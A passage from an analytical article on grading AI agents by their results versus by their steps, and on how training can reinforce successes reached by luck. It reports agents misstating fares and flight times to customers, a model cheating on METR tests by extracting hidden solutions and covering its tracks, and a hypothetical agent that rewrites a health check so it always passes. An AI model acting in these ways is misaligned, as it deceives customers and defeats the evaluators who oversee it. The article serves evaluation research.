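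The drawback of outcome-based grading is that the grade depends on whatever else is in the environment. In the replays of our web-service case, the same mistake would score 98% with the watchdog on and 6% with it off. Outcome-based grading can also miss side effects, such as the crash of `shop-feed`. Liang and colleagues add that a check of the final result can't show where the work went wrong. For example, a meeting at the wrong hour may come from a mistake about time zones or from trusting the wrong email.

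### Scoring a run against other successful runs

*Route-based grading* scores a run by its steps, so it needs a standard for judging them. One possible standard is what other successful runs of the same task did. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, applied this standard to 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For 47 of the tasks, at least five runs passed, which the researchers considered enough to build a reference. These 47 tasks supplied 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

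Their program first labels each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file counts as exploring before the agent has edited it and as verifying afterwards. On 192 sampled steps where human and AI annotators had reached a consensus, the program gave the same label 93.8% of the time.

The program then merges five passing runs of a task into one branching reference. Runs that begin alike share a trunk and split where they take different approaches, so each path through the reference is a known way to succeed. The reference for a run never includes that run itself. Finally, the program gives the run a quality score out of 100:

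q = 0.25·C + 0.25·H + 0.18·K + 0.12·W + 0.10·S + 0.10·O

Each component also runs from 0 to 100:

- C is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers.
- H is coherence, which rises with forward moves, such as from exploring to implementing, and falls with backward moves and blind retries.
- K is the share of the reference's kinds of step that the run matches at least once.
- W is how closely the order of the kinds of step resembles the reference.
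- S is how far the run contains the reference's steps in roughly the right order, without many others.
- O is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were "Ideal" (a score of at least 70), 785 (69.1%) were "Solid" (from 47 up to 70) and 122 (10.7%) were "Lucky Passes" (below 47). On one task, involving a fault in the Python library Requests, five passing runs scored 88, 67, 33, 32 and 22, but SWE-bench gives all five the same grade.

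The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate but ranked sixth for the quality of its passing runs, 18.7% of which were Lucky Passes. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate but ranked third for quality. Sahoo and colleagues warn that its quality rank may partly reflect which tasks it can solve, although the quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved.

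These percentages depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose. They call the 70 a reporting convention. The 47 comes from a pilot with 278 other runs, in which a threshold of 46.4 on a different score best separated passing runs from failing ones. That score weights S at 0.20, coverage of the whole reference at 0.15, coherence at 0.30 and the timing of the kinds of step at 0.35. The researchers rounded the threshold up and applied it to q, which gives every passing run ten points for passing. A passing run is therefore a Lucky Pass if it earns fewer than 37 of the other 90 points.

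The share of Lucky Passes also depends on the choice of reference. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the references with runs from other models only, and 9.2% when they also left Lucky Passes out of them. About one passing run in ten is a fair summary, but a different cutoff could have given a quite different figure.

### Which Lucky Passes are deviant

A Lucky Pass is a run that passed even though its steps scored badly. Consequential deviance differs because it depends on whether the result came about roughly as the agent itself had planned. Sahoo and colleagues sort the 122 runs into five categories, and most of them do not involve deviance.

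| Category | Runs | What happened | Consequential deviance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a fix within eight steps and did not test it | No, unless the fix was a guess |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | The agent made repeated attempts until one worked | Only if it had no reason to expect that another attempt would help |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | The agent fixed part of the fault, and the tests did not cover the rest | The closest match |
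| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searched at great length without focus | No, only wasted work |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent used a sound approach that the reference lacked | No |

Suppose an agent believes that its patch removes a fault completely, but the patch handles only one of two faulty cases, and the tests happen to try only that one. The agent expected to pass because the fault would be gone, but it passed because the tests were weak. The gap in the tests corresponds to the pigs in the gunman example. An important difference is that the gunman's victim dies, whereas the software is still broken. The agent passed the tests by a deviant route but did not make the repair it intended.

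We cannot be sure that all 41 fixes are incomplete, because the program infers this from its signals about the run's steps. On average, these runs covered only 16.7% of the reference. Stricter tests would be better evidence, and might show that some of the fixes were complete but unusual. The 15 valid alternatives are also uncertain, because that category contains whatever the other four leave over and the researchers assigned no categories by hand. If we accept the 15 as valid and remove them, the share of Lucky Passes falls from 10.7% to 9.4%.

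Many brute-force runs resemble the case of the woman who tries twenty keys in turn and opens the door intentionally. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex fixed a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib. It searched the wrong folder, found the right one, wrote a script to reproduce the fault, made a single correct edit and tested it. This was an ordinary success after a correction, although the program counted two-thirds of the steps as wasted. Other runs in the category may be flukes. To tell, we would need to know why each agent expected its next attempt to work.

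In an excessive-exploration run, the agent can waste effort after it has already succeeded. GPT-4.1 needed to change one line in the web framework Django. The tests had passed by step 43, but it continued for another 57 steps and used 2.62 million tokens in all. In an unverified-fix run, the agent is careless because it doesn't check its fix, but the fix itself may still be skilful. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 unverified-fix runs, and repeating the tasks would show whether it understood the faults or guessed.

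Two runs on the Requests task passed even though the agent never edited the faulty file. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the fault and passed after six steps, and GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps. If the records are complete, the tests passed on unchanged software, so neither agent caused the result. These runs would then be like the one in which the watchdog rebooted the machine before the agent's correct command could run.

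The 41 partial fixes make up 3.6% of the 1,136 passing runs. Some of the 41 may be sound fixes, and some of the brute-force runs may have passed by fluke, so the share of deviant passes in this collection is probably a few per cent.

### Successes that break the rules

A company's own rules provide another standard for judging steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, where agents handled requests from customers of an airline and an online shop, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 also judged the runs, reading each transcript along with the company's policy and the expected outcome. It checked whether the agent followed the policy in its actions, stated the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

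Cao and colleagues call a success *corrupt* if the agent reached the required state but failed at least one of the six checks. The last column shows the share of successes that were corrupt.

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Shop | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Shop | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
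| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on result alone but lower once the checks count. Counting the checks has an even larger effect on consistency. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with the label on 94% to 95% of them, so the judge was usually right when it marked a run as corrupt. They did not make the same check on the runs it had passed, so these figures do not show how many violations the judge missed.

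Most corrupt successes are not deviant. In one, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his consent, and charged him $209. The upgrade went through as the agent had planned. In another, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. In both cases, the fault was in what the agent told the customer along the way.

A few runs passed by accident because of how the simulation ended. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy does not allow her to cancel, and the correct outcome is that the reservation stays as it is. Mistral agreed to cancel it anyway and offered her a $100 certificate that she was not entitled to. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before Mistral could make the cancellation. The reservation was unchanged, so the run passed. This isn't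 consequential deviance either, because Mistral was aiming at the opposite result.

GPT-5 passed the same task in a different way. It correctly refused to cancel or change the ticket, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but again the conversation ended before the agent could act. If the booking had gone through, GPT-5 would have failed, because the final check compares the whole database with the expected one and treats any new booking as an error. So outcome-based grading can also fail a run that used a sound method, if the people who defined the acceptable states didn't think of that method.

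### Judges that read only the reply

When developers can't check the final state, many ask a language model to read the customer's request and the agent's final reply and judge whether the agent handled the case well. Mohammadi measured what such a judge misses by simulating a support desk where he knew the right answer to every case. A scripted agent handled each case perfectly. He then introduced a fault at one step of a run, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible, and replayed the rest. He mixed the resulting 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, with 100 clean ones.

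He gave the runs to two judges that used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The *outcome judge* saw only the request and the final reply. The *step judge* saw everything and had instructions to check each step. To measure how well a judge tells faulty runs from clean ones, he used *paired discrimination*:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of the matching clean runs flagged)

A judge that flags everything catches every fault but has a Δ of zero. The table gives the share of faulty runs that each judge flagged, with Δ in brackets.

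| Kind of fault | Runs | Outcome judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply, right result | 125 | 43% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Same reply, wrong result | 75 | 73% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Changed reply, right result | 50 | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| Changed reply, wrong result | 50 | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Clean runs flagged by mistake | 100 | 33% | 0% |

When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the outcome judge reads the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one. It flagged 43% or 73% of these faults only because it also flags many clean runs, so a developer who saw only those percentages would wrongly think it was detecting the faults.

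The outcome judge has less information than a program that checks the final state. Such a program would catch every run with a wrong result, but it would pass the 125 runs in the top row, some of which succeeded by luck. For example, an agent that refunds a customer without checking her eligibility issues the refund intentionally, but if she turns out to be eligible, the refund was correct by luck.

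Judges that see every step also make mistakes. The step judge caught only 9 of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, such as having cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including clean ones. Instructions also mattered. When the 14-billion-parameter model could see every step but was asked only about the reply, it missed about a third of the faults that left the reply unchanged.

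### Deviant success and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. Both reward hacking and consequential deviance can produce a passing run by a route that nobody would have approved, so a low route score may not distinguish them. In reward hacking the route departs from the designers' plan, whereas in consequential deviance it departs from the agent's own plan.

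| What the agent does | The agent's own plan | The designers' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the right service | Matches | Matches |
| Names the wrong service, and the watchdog reboots the machine | Departs | Departs |
| Rewrites the health check so that it always passes | Matches | Departs |

The agent that rewrites the health check passes intentionally, by a reliable method that it understands, and would probably pass the same way if we ran it again. The agent that was saved by the watchdog passed by luck, without exploiting anything, and will probably fail on the next machine. We need a better check or a stricter rule to deal with the first agent, whereas the second needs to get service names right.

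Sometimes the final product doesn't show whether an agent passed by luck or by hacking the tests. Suppose an agent submits a partial fix that passes. It passed by luck if it believed the fault was gone, but it hacked the tests if it noticed which cases they cover and saw no need to do more. We can distinguish the two only by evidence about the agent's plan, such as what it wrote before it stopped work.

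How graders treat reward hacking can greatly change a score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks.

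METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
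| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. This probably understates what it could do without cheating, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removes data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

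METR's standard rule already depends partly on the route, because two runs with the same final state can get different grades. But the rule covers only cheating, so a run counts as a success if an agent's honest mistake happens to lead to the right answer. The rule also depends on detection, because any cheating METR misses is graded as honest work.

### The case against grading the route

One problem with grading the route is that it can penalise good methods for being unusual. Roughly half of the passing runs in Sahoo and colleagues' collection were coherent but overlapped little with the reference. The combined score put these runs in the Solid group, but a score based only on overlap would have marked them as weak. Mohammadi found the same problem with a simple rule that required a fixed order of tool calls. The rule caught all 50 faults of one type that his other rules had missed, but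 on a real model's work at the support desk, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs in which the other rules had found nothing wrong.

A route score can penalise the conduct we most want to see. Sahoo and colleagues' measure of coherence counts a return to exploring, from either implementing or verifying, as a backward move. An agent that tests its fix, sees it fail and returns to the code to find out why therefore loses points. If we applied the measure to our web-service runs, the agent that noticed its mistake would lose points for looking at the list of programs after its first command. The unaware agent never went back to look, so it would score as more coherent.

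Judges also make mistakes, which matter more when real faults are rare. Mohammadi's step judge flagged none of his 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only one run in twenty were faulty, nearly half of the runs it flagged would be clean. The judge's performance on injected faults also may not carry over to real ones. When the same model worked as the agent in 60 cases, rules for detecting faults flagged 13 of its runs, and a judge that checked each step caught only 6 of those.

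A more basic objection to grading by route is that the route often does not matter to the person who wanted the result. Someone who needs a broken program repaired may not care whether the agent took fifty unnecessary steps first. The route does not change whether the repair is sound, so a grade for the route measures the grader's taste as much as the agent's ability.

### When the result is enough

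This objection is right about some uses of a grade and wrong about others. The result alone is enough if both of the following are true:

1. The final check covers everything that matters, including side effects and any rules the agent had to follow.
2. The grade is about the product of this run, and nobody will use it to predict what the agent will do in other circumstances.

A developer deciding whether to accept one patch can often meet both conditions by testing the patch thoroughly, without knowing whether the agent understood the fault. A company deciding whether to let the agent repair all its software does not meet the second condition, and neither does someone who wants to reuse successful runs as training examples. An airline cannot meet the first condition by checking its database, because the database does not record whether an agent lied to a customer about a fare.

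When grading the result is not enough, the easiest improvement is to vary the circumstances and grade the results again, which still avoids judging every step. Graders can run the agent on machines with and without a watchdog, or apply extra tests that the agent has never seen. This would measure control in Shepherd's sense and expose both the unaware agent and the partial fix, without penalising any method that works.

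Violating a rule that the operator has actually set should turn a pass into a failure, as in Cao and colleagues' checks and METR's standard rule. Cao and colleagues admit that their checks treat every violation as equally serious, and a misstated baggage allowance probably shouldn't count as much as an unauthorised charge. It is better to report waste separately than to combine it with the result in a single score, because a sound repair is still a repair even after a long search.

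Some runs pass and break no rule but may still have succeeded by accident. Graders can look for signs of this, such as a missing confirmation or an error that the agent never explained, and have a reviewer compare the agent's plan with what happened. If a language model flags these runs, graders should also give it clean runs of the same tasks and report how many it flags. Otherwise they cannot tell whether it is detecting accidental successes or simply flagging many runs.

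Suppose two agents each attempt 100 repairs on machines with a watchdog and 100 on machines without one. These figures are invented:

| | With a watchdog | Without a watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 40 |
| Agent B | 88 | 85 |

An operator whose only machine has a watchdog, and who does not mind reboots, has a reason to choose Agent A. Agent B is the better choice for anyone else, even though its pass rate is lower on the machines where most people would have tested it. A reviewer can see this without reading any runs, but would have to read some of Agent A's to find out whether it keeps naming the wrong service or has learned to rely on the watchdog.

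## What training learns from results reached by an unintended route

Developers also use grades to train agents, making them more likely to repeat what they did in runs with good grades. If an agent names the wrong service and a watchdog happens to repair the web service, rewarding the agent for the repair strengthens the habit that produced the wrong name. The harm depends on how often that habit succeeds in training and whether it would succeed as often after deployment.

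### How reinforcement learning credits a run

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified form of the *policy-gradient update* behind GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. Without one scaling factor, it is:

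θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment.
- x is the task, and yᵢ is one of the G runs in which the model attempted it.
- Rᵢ is the run's reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- μ is the average reward of the group, which serves as the baseline.
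- π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces run yᵢ when given task x.
- ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that run more likely.

The difference Rᵢ − μ is the run's *advantage*, or credit. Training makes the run more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

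The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the words the model wrote in it, including its tool calls. The update multiplies this sum by a single number, so every step in a run gets the same credit.

Suppose an agent attempts to restore a web service eight times, with these invented results:

| Runs | What happened | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent restarted the right service | 1 | +0.5 |
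| 1 | The agent named the wrong service, and the watchdog rebooted the machine | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | The agent gave up without restarting anything | 0 | −0.5 |

Four of the eight runs pass, so the baseline is 0.5. The wrong name gets a credit of +0.5, the same as the right name gets in each sound run.

The update adds up the credit from every run in which a habit appears, so one lucky run does not determine what the agent learns. Suppose the agent also used the wrong name in two of the four failed runs, and those two failed because the watchdog did not respond in time. The wrong name then gets +0.5 once and −0.5 twice, so the update makes it less likely overall. In general, a habit that succeeds with probability p gets an average credit of p − μ, so training strengthens it if p is higher than μ, the group's success rate.

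### A habit that works only in training

Suppose the agent sometimes looks up the service's name before restarting it and sometimes guesses. Looking up the name succeeds 90% of the time on any machine. Guessing succeeds 95% of the time in training, where every machine has a watchdog, but only 5% of the time in use, where none does.

If the agent uses each habit half the time, its success rate in training is 92.5%. The average credit is 0.95 − 0.925 = +0.025 for guessing and 0.90 − 0.925 = −0.025 for looking up the name, so training favours guessing.

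| Share of runs in which the agent guesses | Success in training | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 91.25% | 68.75% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 93.75% | 26.25% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% |

A developer who sees only the training success rate will think the agent is improving slightly, while its success rate in use falls from 90% to 5%.

The shift towards guessing may take a long time. If a single adjustable number controls the choice between the habits, the push towards guessing is s(1 − s)(0.95 − 0.90), where s is the share of runs in which the agent guesses. The push is 0.0125 when s is 50%, but only about 0.0005 when s is 1%. A habit that starts out rare may therefore stay rare throughout training, even if it earns slightly more.

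The credit for a lucky run does little harm in two situations:

- **The quirk is rare in training.** If only one training machine in a hundred has a watchdog, guessing succeeds about 6% of the time. A few lucky guesses still earn credit, but the failed guesses outweigh them.
- **The quirk is also present in use.** If every machine the agent will ever work on has the same watchdog, guessing really does succeed 95% of the time. The agent is then learning a reliable odd mechanism. It may still have side effects that the reward leaves out, such as interrupted orders to the warehouse.

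### Why rewards for results can improve the route

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers also teaches models to reason correctly. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, the group's average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The average credits, before scaling, are then:

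- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common and flawed reasoning less common, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning. By the same argument, training will favor an agent that looks up service names over one that guesses, as long as looking them up succeeds more often. In the example with a watchdog on every training machine, α is 0.90 and β is 0.95, so training favors the flawed approach instead. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training can then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

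A test of the idea compared a language model with 32 billion parameters before and after this kind of training, measuring the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem succeeds. When only the final answer had to be right, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on two recent sets of math competition problems.

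A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand. The benefit was less clear on easier problems and absent on a set with many physics questions, so the result supports their argument for difficult mathematics but does not establish it for every task.

Flawed reasoning also persisted on easy training questions, those that the untrained model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps of training, the model answered most of these questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. This may be because, once every attempt in a group passes, the average reward is 1 and every attempt gets zero credit, so the update does nothing to remove the flawed reasoning.

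### An experiment with leaky tests

The most direct evidence about accidental passes comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small coding models on 250 short programming tasks, using two versions of training that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task, added later to catch more errors. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and registered the main analyses in advance.

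A program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones was a *rewarded false positive*. The main model had 2,821 of these. Zhang audited them all and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for other reasons. For example, some extra tests rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the task did not allow.

These wrong programs resemble the agent's partial fix, which passes because the tests cover only one of two faulty cases. They look like honest attempts, and a scan found no signs of deliberate cheating. Within a group, they got the same credit as correct programs. In 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was wrong, so wrong programs got all the positive credit.

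Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than models trained with the extra ones. But on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, scored with extra tests, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better. Zhang's 90% interval for this difference ran from −0.42 to +0.74. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

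Zhang calls this effect selection rather than learning. Untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and the weak tests failed to catch them. In the case Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another, so the model had not converged on a single trick.

Selection could still turn an occasional habit into the usual one. An agent that guesses service names, for example, may have sometimes done so before training. It is reassuring, though, that the share of false positives did not grow. One reason may be that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the update does not directly favor wrong programs. Guessing the service's name, by contrast, got a higher reward than looking it up.

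The study also does not rule out a modest effect. Training raised scores on unfamiliar tasks from the main collection by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.74 points would be about a quarter to a third of the gain. Zhang also ran two other small models for 800 steps and found no increase in the share of groups whose passes were all false positives, but for one of them the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. Results may differ for larger models and longer tasks.

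### Errors that average out and errors that recur

A checker that makes random mistakes causes less trouble than one that always rewards the same mistake. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe random errors with two rates. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the chance that a right answer fails. If R\* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

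average reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · R\*

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right answers earn 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the model still learns to favor right answers, but from a weaker signal.

If both rates are known, developers can correct the reward by subtracting ρ₀ and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In this example, a pass then counts as about 1.29 and a failure as about −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the false-negative rate.

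They tested both corrections on a small mathematics model, using a checker that rejected correct answers at a rate that depended on their format. The untrained model averaged 20.3% across six sets of problems. Training with the faulty rewards reduced the average to 17.6%, but training with the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The benefit was smaller with a real rule-based checker. The second correction, combined with a language model that rechecked some rejected answers, raised the same model's average from 31.6% to 33.7%.

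Neither correction would help with the watchdog, because both adjust the reward according to whether the run passed. They treat a run that passed through a reboot the same as one that passed through a correct restart. They also assume that the checker's errors do not depend on what the model did, which Cai and colleagues say may be false in practice.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for random errors varies.

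False positives that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment, a flaw in the checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A flaw that rewarded the opening word "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little by using it. The damage tracked the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model initially used it. This agrees with the invented example, in which the push towards guessing depends on the gap in success and on how often the agent already guesses.

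Gupta and Joshi classify Zhang's leaky tests as errors that the model could not exploit. A watchdog that rescues every bad restart is closer to the "python" case, because the agent can trigger it with a simple habit. But this is an analogy, since most of the experiments used mathematics problems and the survey found no training studies of how faulty checking affects agents on long tasks.

### Training only on successful runs

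Developers often train models by *fine-tuning* them on a collection of good examples, which the models learn to imitate. To build the collection, they may keep every run that passes and discard the rest. Sahoo and colleagues report that the coding collections SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith commonly filter runs this way.

This method would keep four of the eight runs, including one that contains the wrong service name. The model would learn to imitate the wrong name as faithfully as the right ones. Fine-tuning also never gives negative credit, because the method discards the failed runs.

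Keeping only successful runs usually reduces the share of bad habits. Suppose an agent guesses a name in 20 of 100 runs and looks it up in the other 80. If 5 guesses and 72 lookups succeed, guesses make up 5 of the 77 kept runs, or 6.5% rather than 20%. But if guessing succeeds 95% of the time and looking up the name 90%, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of guessing by 95/90. A model that starts with an even mix and copies the kept runs exactly each time will guess in about 63% of runs after ten rounds.

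In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how a model is affected by training to imitate correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Their model answered questions about images, and a second model compared its reasoning with a full solution. In one pass through the training data, about 8.9% of all answers were correct but had flawed reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on sets of 50,000 examples that contained different shares of such answers.

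| Training examples | MathVista | We-Math | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.8 | 59.1 | 64.1 |
| No flawed examples | 78.6 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| 10% flawed | 78.3 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| 20% flawed | 78.3 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| 30% flawed | 77.0 | 61.3 | 72.5 |

MathVista and We-Math test mathematical reasoning, and MMStar tests general understanding of images. With 30% flawed examples, the model lost almost all of its gain on MathVista and a little under half of its gain on We-Math, but very little on MMStar. With 10%, close to the rate Lu and colleagues found in training, the losses were tiny. They point out that the tests may also reward right answers reached by bad reasoning, especially in multiple-choice questions.

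Cheating may spread more easily than honest mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six models then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without these examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance levelled off. The comparison covers too few models to give much idea of how common the problem is, but it shows that a small share of bad examples can be enough for some models.

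### Rewarding individual steps

An obvious remedy is to reward each step, so that the wrong service name loses credit even when the run succeeds. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding steps on school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same number of wrong answers, but correcting the reasoning behind right answers required feedback on steps or a model trained to imitate that feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that a model trained on human judgements of steps was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on final results. They released about 800,000 of these judgements.

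A *process reward model* scores steps automatically, so people don't have to judge every new run. But the model being trained can learn to get high scores from it without reasoning better. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model's score on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward. In another case, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers only rephrased the responses. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in the collection released in 2023 are wrong.

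Developers can limit the damage by using step scores sparingly. In one study, researchers avoided the hacking by using the process reward model only when every attempt in a group had failed. This helps a model learn from failures, but it does not address groups in which some attempts succeeded by accident.

Another option is to judge the whole route against a known solution. When Lu and colleagues gave their judge only the final answer instead of the full solution, their trained model's average score on eight tests fell from 66.7 to 64.7, with lower scores on seven tests and a higher score on one. This suggests that checking the route helps, but doing so requires a full solution for each question and a large model to read every response. This method would be harder to apply to an agent that repairs machines, because there may be many good routes and no written solution.

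### Varying the environment and improving the tests

Developers can also make a bad habit fail during training. If some training machines have no watchdog, guessing the service's name earns less reward on average. When 90% of the machines have a watchdog, guessing succeeds 86% of the time and looking up the name still succeeds 90% of the time, so training favours looking it up. Guessing succeeds more often only if more than about 94% of the machines have a watchdog.

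The training machines need more variety when the better habit works less often. If looking up the name succeeded only 60% of the time, training would favour guessing unless at least 39% of the machines lacked a watchdog. Developers also have to know, or guess, which features to vary. Varying the watchdog does not help if the agent is exploiting service names that are the same on every training machine.

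The evidence for varied environments as a remedy is mostly indirect, and Gupta and Joshi's table of ten families of remedies does not include them. The closest result comes from logic puzzles, where models had learned to list the expected labels instead of finding the underlying rule. When the checker also tested whether an answer held up on versions of the puzzle with the same structure, the training reward stayed close to the true one.

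Developers can apply the same idea to single runs by replaying successful ones under changed conditions. In the group of eight runs, they could replay the four successful command sequences with the watchdog off. The three sound runs would still pass, but the misfired run would fail. The baseline would fall to 0.375, giving each sound run a credit of +0.625 and the misfired run −0.375. This would need extra runs and a machine whose state the developers can restore.

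Better tests are easier to provide. A health check for the web-service task could also fail any run in which another program crashed. Zhang's extra tests removed the 8.37 points of inflated reward but improved the model's ability very little. Some of them were also too strict and rejected correct programs.

Zhang found a way to decide, before training and with little compute, where better tests are needed. The method samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checks which pass the weak tests but fail stronger ones. On the 77 tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. The method requires stronger tests, at least for the audit.

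Gupta and Joshi report similar successes with agents. In one study, stricter grading reduced the rate at which agents exploited flaws from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success on the tasks. In another, researchers repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. However, when language models wrote the new tests, 61.9% of the tests rejected a known correct solution. A developer who replaces weak tests, which reward lucky runs, with defective strict ones will penalize sound runs.

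### Filtering runs by route

Developers who fine-tune on past runs can also choose those with good routes. *ClawTrack* (2026) tested this on about 20,000 runs by leading models. Models of three sizes were fine-tuned on either the 5,000 runs with the best scores for their steps or 5,000 successful runs picked at random. Compared with random selection, choosing runs by their steps raised the score for succeeding at least once in three attempts by 10 points for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 19 for the largest. Scoring the steps added about 21% to the number of input tokens processed.

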